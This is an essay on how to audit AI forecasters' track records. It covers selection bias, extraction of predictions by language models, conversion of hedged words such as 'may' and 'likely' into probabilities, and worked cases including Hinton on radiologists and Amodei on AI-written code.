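The scorecard correctly reports this as "1 of 5", or 20%, but the figure does not measure the accuracy of AI forecasters in general. Forecasts become well known by being startling, and startling things seldom happen on schedule. Some become better known after they fail, and people probably repeat Hinton's remark today largely because radiologists are still in demand. All five settled forecasts also predicted that AI would reach some milestone. Yann LeCun expected human-level AI to take about a decade, but his forecast is among the seven still open, so the 20% does not include a sceptic's forecast. It is not anyone's personal record either, because each of the five people appears once.

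Five forecasts would be too few to estimate a hit rate even if the makers had drawn them at random. With one hit in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. Adding two safe forecasts, like numbers 3 and 4 in the sample ledger, would have raised the score from 20% to 43% if both had come true.

*Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly* (Cuth, 2026) collects technology predictions made between 1940 and 2026. Cuth admits in the caveats that the page gathers those that "came due unfulfilled", because successful predictions don't make a compelling archive. Cuth deserves credit for disclosing this, yet still concludes that smart people consistently underestimate how long hard technology takes. That may be true, but a collection of late and failed predictions would look the same whether such predictions were common or rare.

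An auditor's opinions can also influence which predictions are included. A Reddit user posted a list of failed predictions by Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent AI sceptic, in a forum that favours rapid AI progress. To check whether the user had picked the worst ones, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to (Luu, 2026, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*). Luu concluded that the user had chosen some of the more absurd-sounding predictions but had not made the record look worse than it was.

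One item on the Reddit list, however, wrongly had Zitron predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The original post said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI did raise the money. Luu left this prediction out of the new list as well, reasoning that almost any company losing money must do one or the other.

Luu's method is better than collecting whatever people on Reddit enjoy mocking, but nobody knows which predictions ChatGPT left out or why. For an earlier audit of futurists, Luu read several whole books and generally stopped when an author began repeating themselves. Luu found Zitron so repetitive that this rule would have ended the search after a few predictions. Such a rule can therefore shorten one person's list much more than another's.

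### Collecting from a whole forum

HN Predictions collected all 14,035 of its forecasts from 670 archived prediction threads. It includes forecasts whether or not anyone remembered them, so the dull and embarrassing ones are there too. This makes its hit rate of 41% far more informative than the AI Forecast Ledger's 20%.

The site collects forecasts only from prediction threads, though it describes its contents as every Hacker News prediction since 2008. These threads leave out passing remarks, such as a comment under a product announcement that the company will be bankrupt in a year. People who answer an invitation to predict also know that somebody may check, and they may be more careful than usual, or more playful. A third of the forecasts (4,729) date from 2020 and only 45 from 2012, so the totals depend heavily on what people were thinking in one unusual year. A user who made two forecasts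 in these threads may have made fifty elsewhere, so the site can't supply anyone's complete record.

*HN Time Capsule* (2025), on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website, takes the opposite approach to the same forum. It covers every discussion on the front page in December 2015 (30 a day for 31 days, or 930). ChatGPT 5.1 compared each one with what happened over the following decade, at a cost of about $60. This approach includes passing remarks, and ten years is long enough to settle most of them. But it covers only one month, and only subjects popular enough to reach the front page.

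### The Arb study of three science fiction writers

The most careful attempt to avoid choosing forecasters for their successes is Karnofsky (2022), *The track record of futurists seems fine*. A question about AI led Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, to ask whether thoughtful people's predictions about the distant future are ever any good. Karnofsky describes looking for people who were not famous for having been right, remembering the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction" and searching for it online, which turned up Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky also briefly checked whether their predictions were relevant, but reports not having tried and discarded anyone else.

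Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to collect the forecasts of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Its researchers gathered all the digital copies they could find of the writers' nonfiction, about a third of the total, in 475 files. They left out the fiction because it had made the writers famous. They searched the files with pattern-matching software and by hand, then worked with contractors to score hundreds of predictions. Arb published the data and offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell changed by their corrections. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%. Most of the forecasts were for thirty or more years ahead.

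Reading several sources for each writer changed at least one judgement. Karnofsky was impressed by Heinlein's remark that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until another source turned up in which Heinlein predicted that cancer, the common cold and tooth decay "will all be conquered". An admirer who had read only the first source could have quoted the remark as a hit.

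The main weakness of the collection is the missing two-thirds. Arb used what was available in digital form, which is not a random sample. Publishers may be quicker to reissue essays that have aged well. If Asimov was right half the time in the third that Arb covered, and the rest contains forecasts at the same rate, his overall hit rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Neither extreme is likely, but a much smaller random sample would have given a narrower range.

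### Finding forecasts with language models

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent on collecting data. Language models could cut that time sharply, and several projects now use them to process more text than a team of readers could manage. Feedbagel (2026) describes one that extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Gary Marcus's newsletter posts. Another project built a database of tens of thousands of predictions, and the economist Alex Tabarrok discovered that it ranked him as the best individual forecaster in the world. But in *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026) advised readers to treat the numbers with caution, because some of the statements that the AI had marked as predictions seemed to be about current events. Such mistakes probably raise hit rates, since people are right about the present more often than about the future.

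Few projects publish measured error rates. Spicer tested how well language models could reproduce Arb's work and called the early results promising (*Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, 2025). Spicer's separate write-up, *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, describes a test on one newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions about technology. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17.

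In a run that Spicer considered representative, the software listed 15 predictions, which matched 10 of Arb's 14. It found none that Arb had missed, and some of the 15 were parts of a single Arb prediction. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, and Spicer suspected that it had excluded them as unrelated to technology. The other two, about a space station and a return to the moon, had probably been merged into other predictions about space. If so, the inclusion and merging rules caused all four misses. Seven of the ten matched predictions received the same score that Arb had given them.

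One article is a small test, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and o1, so the miss rate of 29% is out of date. A larger test looked at a simpler task, deciding whether a tweet about cryptocurrency contains a prediction at all. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and human readers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.749. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

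κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

About 36% of the tweets in the finished dataset were labeled "predictive". If the model and the readers both used that label 36% of the time, they would agree on 54% of tweets by chance, and a kappa of 0.749 would mean that they disagreed on roughly one tweet in nine. The study's rules also required annotators to record only the main prediction when a tweet contained several. That is reasonable for measuring the mood of a market, but an audit that followed this rule would leave forecasts out of the denominator.

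Errors do more damage when they favour one side. Luu noticed that ChatGPT sometimes misread Zitron's posts, usually turning them into failed predictions. A person should therefore check every extracted forecast against the original wording. This catches false entries, but not forecasts the model missed.

A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations can also estimate how many forecasts a search has missed. Suppose a person finds 80 forecasts in a set of posts, and a model working separately finds 70, with 56 on both lists. The person found 56 of the model's 70, or 80%, and so probably found about 80% of all the forecasts. That makes the total about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two lists contain 94 different forecasts, so about six are still missing. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes that the person and the model miss forecasts independently, and both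 are likely to miss one hidden in a joke or an aside.

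## Turning hedged statements into claims that can be scored

Many of a pundit's statements are too vague to mark right or wrong as written. For example, "AI could soon transform medicine" gives no probability, no date and no test of what counts as transformed. Its author can claim success after almost any advance and, if none comes, can say the statement only described a possibility. To score it, an auditor has to guess the probability, date and test the author had in mind. The auditor should publish these guesses beside the original words so that readers can dispute them.

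### Filling the gaps in a forecast

| What is missing | Invented example | Repair | What the repair assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability | "AI shares could crash this year" | Replace "could" with a number or a range | The author used the word as most readers do |
| A definite date | "Soon AI will do most legal research" | Give "soon" a fixed length, the same for everyone | The author had a similar period in mind |
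| Any deadline | "The AI bubble will burst" | Take a date from the context, such as advice to sell this year; if there is none, leave the call unscored | The advice and the forecast cover the same period |
| A threshold | "AI shares will fall sharply" | Set a figure, such as 30% | The author would not have counted a smaller fall |
| A condition | "This lab will go bankrupt", later defended with "unless it found new investors" | Score the original words | An author who relied on a condition would have stated it |
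| A definition | "AGI will arrive by 2027" | Use the author's own earlier definition, or failing that a published one | The author had not changed the meaning |

The auditor should turn every hedged statement into a scorable claim before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, they may be tempted to read "soon" as two years for a pundit they dislike and five years for one they admire.

Surveys can help an auditor set deadlines for forecasts with vague dates. In the 1960s David Wark asked American intelligence analysts and policy officers what common expressions meant to them. He reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. An auditor who allowed three years would mark forecasts wrong while most of these readers still considered them open. Allowing five years is safer, but the auditor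 has to wait longer to score the forecast.

How to score a condition depends on when the forecaster states it. If a pundit writes "if interest rates rise, a major AI company will go bankrupt", and rates do not rise, the forecast counts as neither a hit nor a miss. A condition added after a miss should not change the score, because a forecaster can always think of one. Scorers should still count conditions stated in advance separately, because a forecast that depends on four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, can be scored only one time in sixteen. A pundit who always writes this way will rarely be wrong.

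Undefined terms are the hardest to repair. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but forecasters disagree about which work and how close a match. Anthropic was more specific in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 and described systems that would equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* still had to give that description a testable meaning before assessing it. Equalling a prizewinner could mean passing the same examinations or making discoveries of the same importance, and AI might do one years before the other. If the forecaster's other writing doesn't show which meaning was intended, the auditor can publish a verdict for each.

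### What readers understand by "likely" and "may"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, later recalled that a State Department official asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

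Kent's remedy, set out in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), was a five-step scale. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. "Likely" was a synonym for "probable". Kent left "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the scale, reserving them for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Under this scheme, a pundit who writes that AI "may" cause a recession has given no odds.

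Kent also considered the phrase "I think it is likely", which pundits use constantly. If "I think" and "likely" each meant 75%, multiplying them would give 56%. Kent judged that writers add "I think" out of modesty and seldom mean to change the odds, so an auditor should take the probability from "likely" alone.

Much larger surveys have since shown which words carry a reasonably stable meaning. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, and released the answers as an open dataset (Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, describes the method). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated these figures from 5,174 respondents:

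| Phrase | Median answer | Range after removing the lowest and highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

People broadly agree on what "likely" and "almost certain" mean, but the "possibility" phrases are as troublesome as they were in 1951. The British government defines "realistic possibility" as a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, yet the phrase had the widest spread of answers in the quiz. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%.

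Wark's survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers had found much the same division decades earlier. Of the analysts, 83% put "likely" within ten points of 70%, while only 53% put "possibly" within ten points of its most common answer. But 73% put "may" between 40% and 60%, which is higher than the quiz suggests. An auditor can therefore cite credible sources for reading "may" as 50%, as 40%, or as no probability at all.

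What people mean by "likely" also depends on the subject. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described the chance of setting off an avalanche. One possible reason is that a 10% chance of an avalanche already seems high to someone who has to cross the slope. A pundit who calls an AI catastrophe "likely" might also mean a chance of 50% or less.

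Publishing an official scale also doesn't make readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability the writer might have meant. They compared each answer with the official range by dividing the overlap between the two ranges by the full span the ranges covered together. If a reader answers 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%.

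The average overlap was 32% for readers who saw only the words, 39% for those who also had a link to the official table, and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets after the phrase. Fewer than half of the readers with the link clicked on it. An auditor who converts words into numbers should print the number next to each quotation, because few readers will look it up in an appendix.

The evidence is mixed on whether people interpret "unlikely" less consistently than "likely", so it is not a reason to treat AI sceptics and optimists differently. Wintle and colleagues found that answers varied more for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points compared with 13 for "likely". That could make sceptics slightly harder to score, since they say "unlikely" more often. In Kucharski's quiz, however, answers varied by almost the same amount for both words.

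### Choosing a number, a range or no score

One way to turn a word like "likely" into a probability is to take a number from a published table. This is quick and anyone can check it, but the tables differ. "Likely" covers 55–80% in the US intelligence directive that Wintle and colleagues tested. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). If a "likely" event fails to happen, the squared error is 0.46 using the midpoint of the US range (67.5%) and 0.69 using the midpoint of the IPCC range (83%), so the auditor has to commit to one table in advance.

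Another is to score the call at both ends of the range that readers commonly understand. Suppose the pundit in the sample ledger had put forecast 5 as "A major AI company may go bankrupt this year". From the quiz, "may" runs from 20% to 60%. The squared gap between probability and outcome is then:

| | "May" read as 20% | "May" read as 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No bankruptcy (what happened) | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.6² = 0.36 |
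| Bankruptcy | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.4² = 0.16 |

The score for the actual outcome is nine times as bad under the higher reading. On a list of ten calls, the reading of this one word changes the average by 0.032. It also determines whether the pundit was wrong in the ordinary sense, because someone who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen.

The same table shows how "may" protects a pundit, who can call it a mild warning if the company survives, scoring 0.04, or a serious one if it fails, scoring 0.16. Both scores beat the 0.25 for saying 50%. A single stated probability cannot beat 0.25 for both outcomes, because anything other than 50% scores worse than 0.25 for one of them.

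An auditor must assign a word the same probability wherever a pundit uses it in the same way. Suppose a pundit said that each of two events "may" happen, and only one did. Reading "may" as 20% both times gives an average Brier score of 0.34, and reading it as 60% both times gives 0.26, where lower is better. An admirer could report 0.10 by reading it as 60% for the event that happened and 20% for the one that didn't. The auditor should therefore calculate each pundit's range of scores across every consistent reading. If two pundits' ranges don't overlap, their ranking doesn't depend on what their words meant.

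A panel of readers who don't know the outcome can also estimate the probability that a passage conveys. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) examined this kind of inference because most forecasting research had covered only clear events with numerical probabilities. The method suits passages where the tone matters more than any one word, but it takes more work than looking up a word in a table.

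A language model can convert hedged words into probabilities more cheaply than a human reader, but with a slight bias. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions and compared the answers with earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher numbers. For "possible" they averaged about 51%, against 37% for people. When a "possible" event does not happen, the models' average gives a squared error of 0.26 instead of 0.14. An auditor who uses a model should therefore tell it which table of probabilities to apply instead of asking for its own estimates.

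The last option is to mark the statement "not scorable". This is right for "AI will change everything" and for any call that could be scored only by turning it into a new forecast. The number of unscorable statements must always appear next to the score, because "0.18 on 12 forecasts, 3 unscorable" and "0.18 on 12 forecasts, 60 unscorable" describe very different pundits.

### Hinton on radiologists

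In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said on stage that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was "going to do better than radiologists" within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger scores this as a miss. Its rule would have counted the forecast as correct if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, as shown by falling demand or headcount. But the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%, according to the AI Forecast Ledger.

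Those dates do not match the forecast's own period, but the Ledger also cites a continuing shortage of radiologists, so its verdict on employment is sound. That verdict does not address whether deep learning does better than radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training people. He writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. AI could therefore become better at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

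The Ledger's employment version does have a basis in Hinton's own words, though. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes him comparing radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, which suggests that their jobs were about to disappear. The fair solution is two entries, one for jobs and one for performance.

The performance version also missed its five-year deadline. About five years after the remark, SIIM, a society for imaging specialists, wrote in *What will imaging AI look like in 10 years* that much more work was needed before AI could work entirely on its own. Working alone is a stricter test than doing better than radiologists, but Hinton's later comments support the same verdict. He told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, as AuntMinnie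 reported in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

Hinton also hedged the timing. In the slightly paraphrased version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he adds that "it might be ten years". Wachter's quotation has an ellipsis at that point, so an auditor who copied it would miss the later date.

Whether the forecast holds by the later date, the end of 2026, depends on how much of radiologists' work AI has to do better. For some kinds of image it has come true. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that AI tools interpret certain images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better. But Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, wrote in 2025 that most tools looked for a single condition in a single type of image. The claim that AI now does better across everything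 radiologists read would need a test on that whole range of scans, and an auditor should leave it unsettled until there is one. The five-year forecast is a miss whichever version one grades, but Hinton came closer on the technology than on the jobs, which the headcount alone does not show.

### Amodei on computer code

In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in Washington on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The deadline for that forecast is therefore 10 September 2025. He then said that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". In the same answer, he said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how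 to design it.

Within three days, a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the hedge from the second forecast. It had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

Neither forecast specified whose code he meant, and after the deadline that became the main point of dispute. In an October 2025 conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei said that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he replied that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim that month, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The verdict depends on which code counts:

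| Reading of "the code" | Evidence from around the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional programming | About 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025 | Miss |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared projects | About 50%, on Redwood Research's estimate | Miss |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run only once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure | Not settled |
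| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90% on a minority of teams | Hit |

The Microsoft figure comes from AI Productivity, which also gives about 25% for Google in late 2024. These figures cover only two companies, and companies count AI-written code in different ways, but both figures are so far below 90% that better data would probably not change the verdict.

The first reading fits the words best, because Amodei was answering a question about jobs in general and did not mention Anthropic's own programmers in that passage. The last reading is too easy to satisfy, since a large company will often have some team far ahead of the rest. Redwood Research took the forecast to be about Anthropic, a reading it described as charitable, and still concluded that the forecast had probably failed. On that reading, his forecast was too early but not wildly wrong, because Redwood Research expected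 90% to take about 9 to 15 months instead of 6.

Scoring the missed six-month forecast requires a probability, and "I think we'll be there" does not include one. Redwood Research assumed that Amodei's best guess was the middle of his three-to-six-month range, four and a half months, and inferred about a 65% chance by the six-month deadline. That gives a squared error of 0.65², or 0.42. The twelve-month forecast used "may", so a critic who quotes both forecasts as equally confident misrepresents it. If "may" means a probability of 20% to 60% and the auditor applies the forecast to all professional programming, it would score between 0.04 and 0.36, because AI was not writing essentially all of that code by March 2026.

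### Whether it is fair to supply the numbers

Amodei never said 65%, and he could reasonably object to a score that depends on it. Some of Kent's colleagues made a similar complaint about the five-step scale. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision", and Kent admitted that many readers would miss exact meanings however carefully writers chose their words.

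Readers assign their own probabilities to "likely" or "may" when deciding how seriously to take a warning, even if an auditor doesn't. Kucharski's quiz shows how widely those estimates differ. An auditor who publishes a number at least gives the forecaster something definite to dispute. Printing the whole range avoids false precision, and using the same table for optimists and sceptics prevents the auditor from reading "likely" as 60% for friends and 85% for opponents. A single rule can still suit some people's habits of speech better than others', so the auditor should ask each forecaster for corrections.

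If a forecaster corrects the auditor's guess about what a prediction meant before anybody knows the outcome, the auditor should use the correction, because the forecaster is committing to a number or a definition that could still prove wrong. The auditor should print a later correction beside the verdict without changing the score. Hinton's explanation that he meant only image analysis may well be accurate, but he gave it nearly nine years after the forecast, when everyone could see which version had done better.

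Redwood Research also worried that criticising Amodei's forecast would discourage company heads from making specific predictions at all. Reporting how many statements were too vague to score reduces this problem, because vague statements then damage a forecaster's record too. It is reasonable to ask pundits for numbers. In the same interview, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of a broader forecast, that within about two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely on a computer.

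## Deciding what came true, and when

Even a clearly worded forecast can be judged wrongly. Judges who admire or dislike the author may read the evidence generously or harshly, and some forecasts come only partly true. An audit done while some deadlines are still ahead will also settle some kinds of forecast sooner than others, which can make a mediocre record look nearly perfect.

### A procedure for verdicts

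Forecast 10 in the sample ledger, that robotaxis would open in a named city, came true. Suppose instead that on 20 December an operator had begun driving passengers around the city, but only people it had invited. The pundit's admirers and critics would disagree about whether this was a hit or just a private trial. The auditor can prevent this argument by writing resolution criteria before looking at the outcome. For example, the forecast could count as a hit if any member of the public could book a driverless ride by 31 December, according to the operator's website or a local newspaper. Under that rule, the forecast would be a miss regardless of who made it.

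Most auditors start after the deadline, when they already know roughly what happened. They can ask someone who hasn't followed the subject to write the criteria from each forecast's wording, or at least write the criteria for every forecast themselves before checking any of them.

Two or more judges then apply the criteria separately, with the forecasters' names removed. Judges may still recognise some forecasts, such as Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists. They should note which forecasters they recognised, so that the auditor can check whether those forecasts got more lenient or harsher verdicts than the rest.

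The auditor also needs a rule for ambiguous cases before any arise. A simple rule is to have a third judge decide when the first two disagree, and to mark a forecast "unresolvable" if the criteria don't cover what happened or there is no evidence either way. Unresolvable forecasts count as neither hits nor misses, but their number should appear beside the score. HN Predictions lists 127 of them, about one for every 45 forecasts it has marked true, partly true or false. The auditor should store each verdict with the source, an archived copy, the date and a one-sentence reason.

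Publishing how often the judges agreed shows how much the verdicts depend on who made them. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used earlier for the cryptocurrency tweets, behaves oddly when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose two judges grade 100 bold forecasts, most of which failed:

| | Judge B: true | Judge B: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: true** | 2 | 4 |
| **Judge A: false** | 4 | 90 |

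The two judges agree on 92 of the 100 forecasts. Each judge calls 6% of the forecasts true, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If each judge had called half the forecasts true, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language models as judges, leaves out kappa for this reason, in favor of two alternatives. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is twice the agreement minus one, which is 0.84 here. Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but sets chance agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "true" verdicts. Here q is 6%, so AC1 is 0.91.

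In an audit of pundits, though, the low kappa is a useful warning. The judges agreed that two forecasts came true but disagreed about eight others, so most of the possible hits depend on which judge one believes. PABAK and AC1 don't show this, so an auditor who uses them should also report the four counts.

### What half credit assumes

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months in each edition and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial is a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition".

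| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | With half credit | If every partial were a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The predictions made in 2025 did much worse than the earlier ones under the strict count, somewhat worse when partials get half credit, and slightly better when partials count as full hits. Half of the 2025 predictions were partials, compared with about one in seven of the earlier ones.

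Half credit assumes that two partials are worth one hit and that all partials are equally close to being right. The verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* don't fit these assumptions well. One prediction graded partial was that Donald Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws, but the authors found no such ruling, so the more surprising part of the prediction had failed. Another was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. The authors graded it before the November vote, so "open" would have been a more accurate label.

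Some of the hits were graded generously too. In 2021 the report predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The record-holding model scored 90.88% with 2.44 billion parameters. Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth as many. It met neither condition, but the authors graded the prediction a hit because the model had "almost matched" the record. They were stricter about another near miss, giving themselves a partial when they had predicted at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning and found about four.

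Two more hits look doubtful. One was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. The evidence was that one song had "already" done this and that another had reached number 27 in Germany. The other was that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running AI models. The evidence was that Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and that big cloud companies were designing their own chips. According to the scorecard, the 2024 edition had broadened the wording. Counting all three hits as misses would lower the overall strict hit rate from 48% to 43%.

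Readers can make such corrections because the authors publish a reason for every verdict. They also acknowledge that they grade themselves and warn readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts. An auditor who wants to award partial credit should decide before the outcome which conditions earn it and how much each is worth, and should still report the strict hit rate. The same rules must apply to any baseline, because a simple rival forecast can also easily earn credit for vaguely agreeing with a trend.

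### Early verdicts

The 96% hit rate that HN Predictions shows for 2029 comes from early verdicts, which are nearly always hits. Of its forecasts for 2023, whose deadlines have passed, 516 were true, 197 partly true and 808 false, a strict hit rate of 34%. The difference between the two rates is probably not due to the forum's users becoming nearly three times as accurate.

Suppose 100 forecasts each say that something will happen within ten years, and four come true each year. After three years the record is 12 hits and no misses, but at the deadline it is 40 hits and 60 misses.

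A forecast that something will *not* happen by a deadline, such as "There will be no AGI before 2030", could be proved wrong tomorrow but can't be proved right until the deadline. The reverse is true of a forecast that something will happen. An audit in 2026 that scores each forecast as soon as it is settled would therefore count the optimists' hits and the sceptics' misses years before it could count the rest. This would favour the optimists even if both groups were equally accurate.

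The effect on HN Predictions as a whole is small, because most of its verdicts are about earlier years. Leaving out every forecast for 2026 or later lowers its hit rate from 41% to 39%. But a pundit who talks mainly about the 2030s may have a record made up entirely of early verdicts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of AI systems as forecasters. Researchers often test a system on old questions whose answers they already know. One of the paper's examples is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so anyone compiling settled questions before then could include this one only if the answer was no. A system can use knowledge of how the researchers chose the questions to work out the answer without forecasting. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of the questions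 in one dataset had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

Critics can also declare a miss too soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this his "clearest miss" when the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter pointed out that it was not yet April, and the reviewer softened the wording. A later review on the same forum, *Situational Awareness*, states what evidence would change each of its grades.

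The simplest remedy is to score forecasts only after their deadlines, even if they came true early. The AI Forecast Ledger leaves forecasts out of its hit rate until they are "settled". This is better than guessing, but it still biases the hit rate upward, because an early success counts as settled while a forecast that is heading for failure stays open. Waiting for the deadline removes this bias, but long-range forecasts then take years to score.

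An auditor who can't wait for every deadline to pass can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It includes each forecast for as long as the auditor has observed it. Suppose a pundit made ten forecasts three years ago and ten more one year ago, each saying that something would happen within five years. Three of the older forecasts have come true, one in each year, and so has one of the newer ones.

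| Year after the forecast | Open at the start | Came true | Share remaining open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2 | 18/20 |
| Second | 9 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Third | 8 | 1 | 7/8 |

The nine newer forecasts that are still open drop out after the first year because their second year isn't over yet. Multiplying each year's share of forecasts that did not come true gives 18/20 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 0.7, so an estimated 30% of the pundit's forecasts come true within three years. Counting only settled forecasts would give four hits out of four, or 100%. Dividing the four hits by all twenty forecasts would give 20%, which is too low because it treats the newer forecasts as if they had had three years to come true.

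The method assumes that the newer forecasts will turn out like the older ones, and it does not cover the fourth and fifth years. It also measures how often the named events happen, so forecasts that something *won't* happen need a separate calculation, in which a low figure is good.

### How far off *AI 2027* was

A verdict of true or false leaves out the size of the error. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading AI company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. A strict count would record the first prediction as a miss and the second as a hit.

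The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimates how fast reality moved compared with the scenario. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were grading a scenario they had co-written. For each quantity they calculated a "pace of progress", where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. If the scenario allowed six months for a rise that took nine, for example, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. The measure also works for sceptics, whose predictions get a pace above 1 if progress is faster than they expected. A pace of 1.54 is as far off as a pace of 0.65, since 1 ÷ 0.65 is about 1.54.

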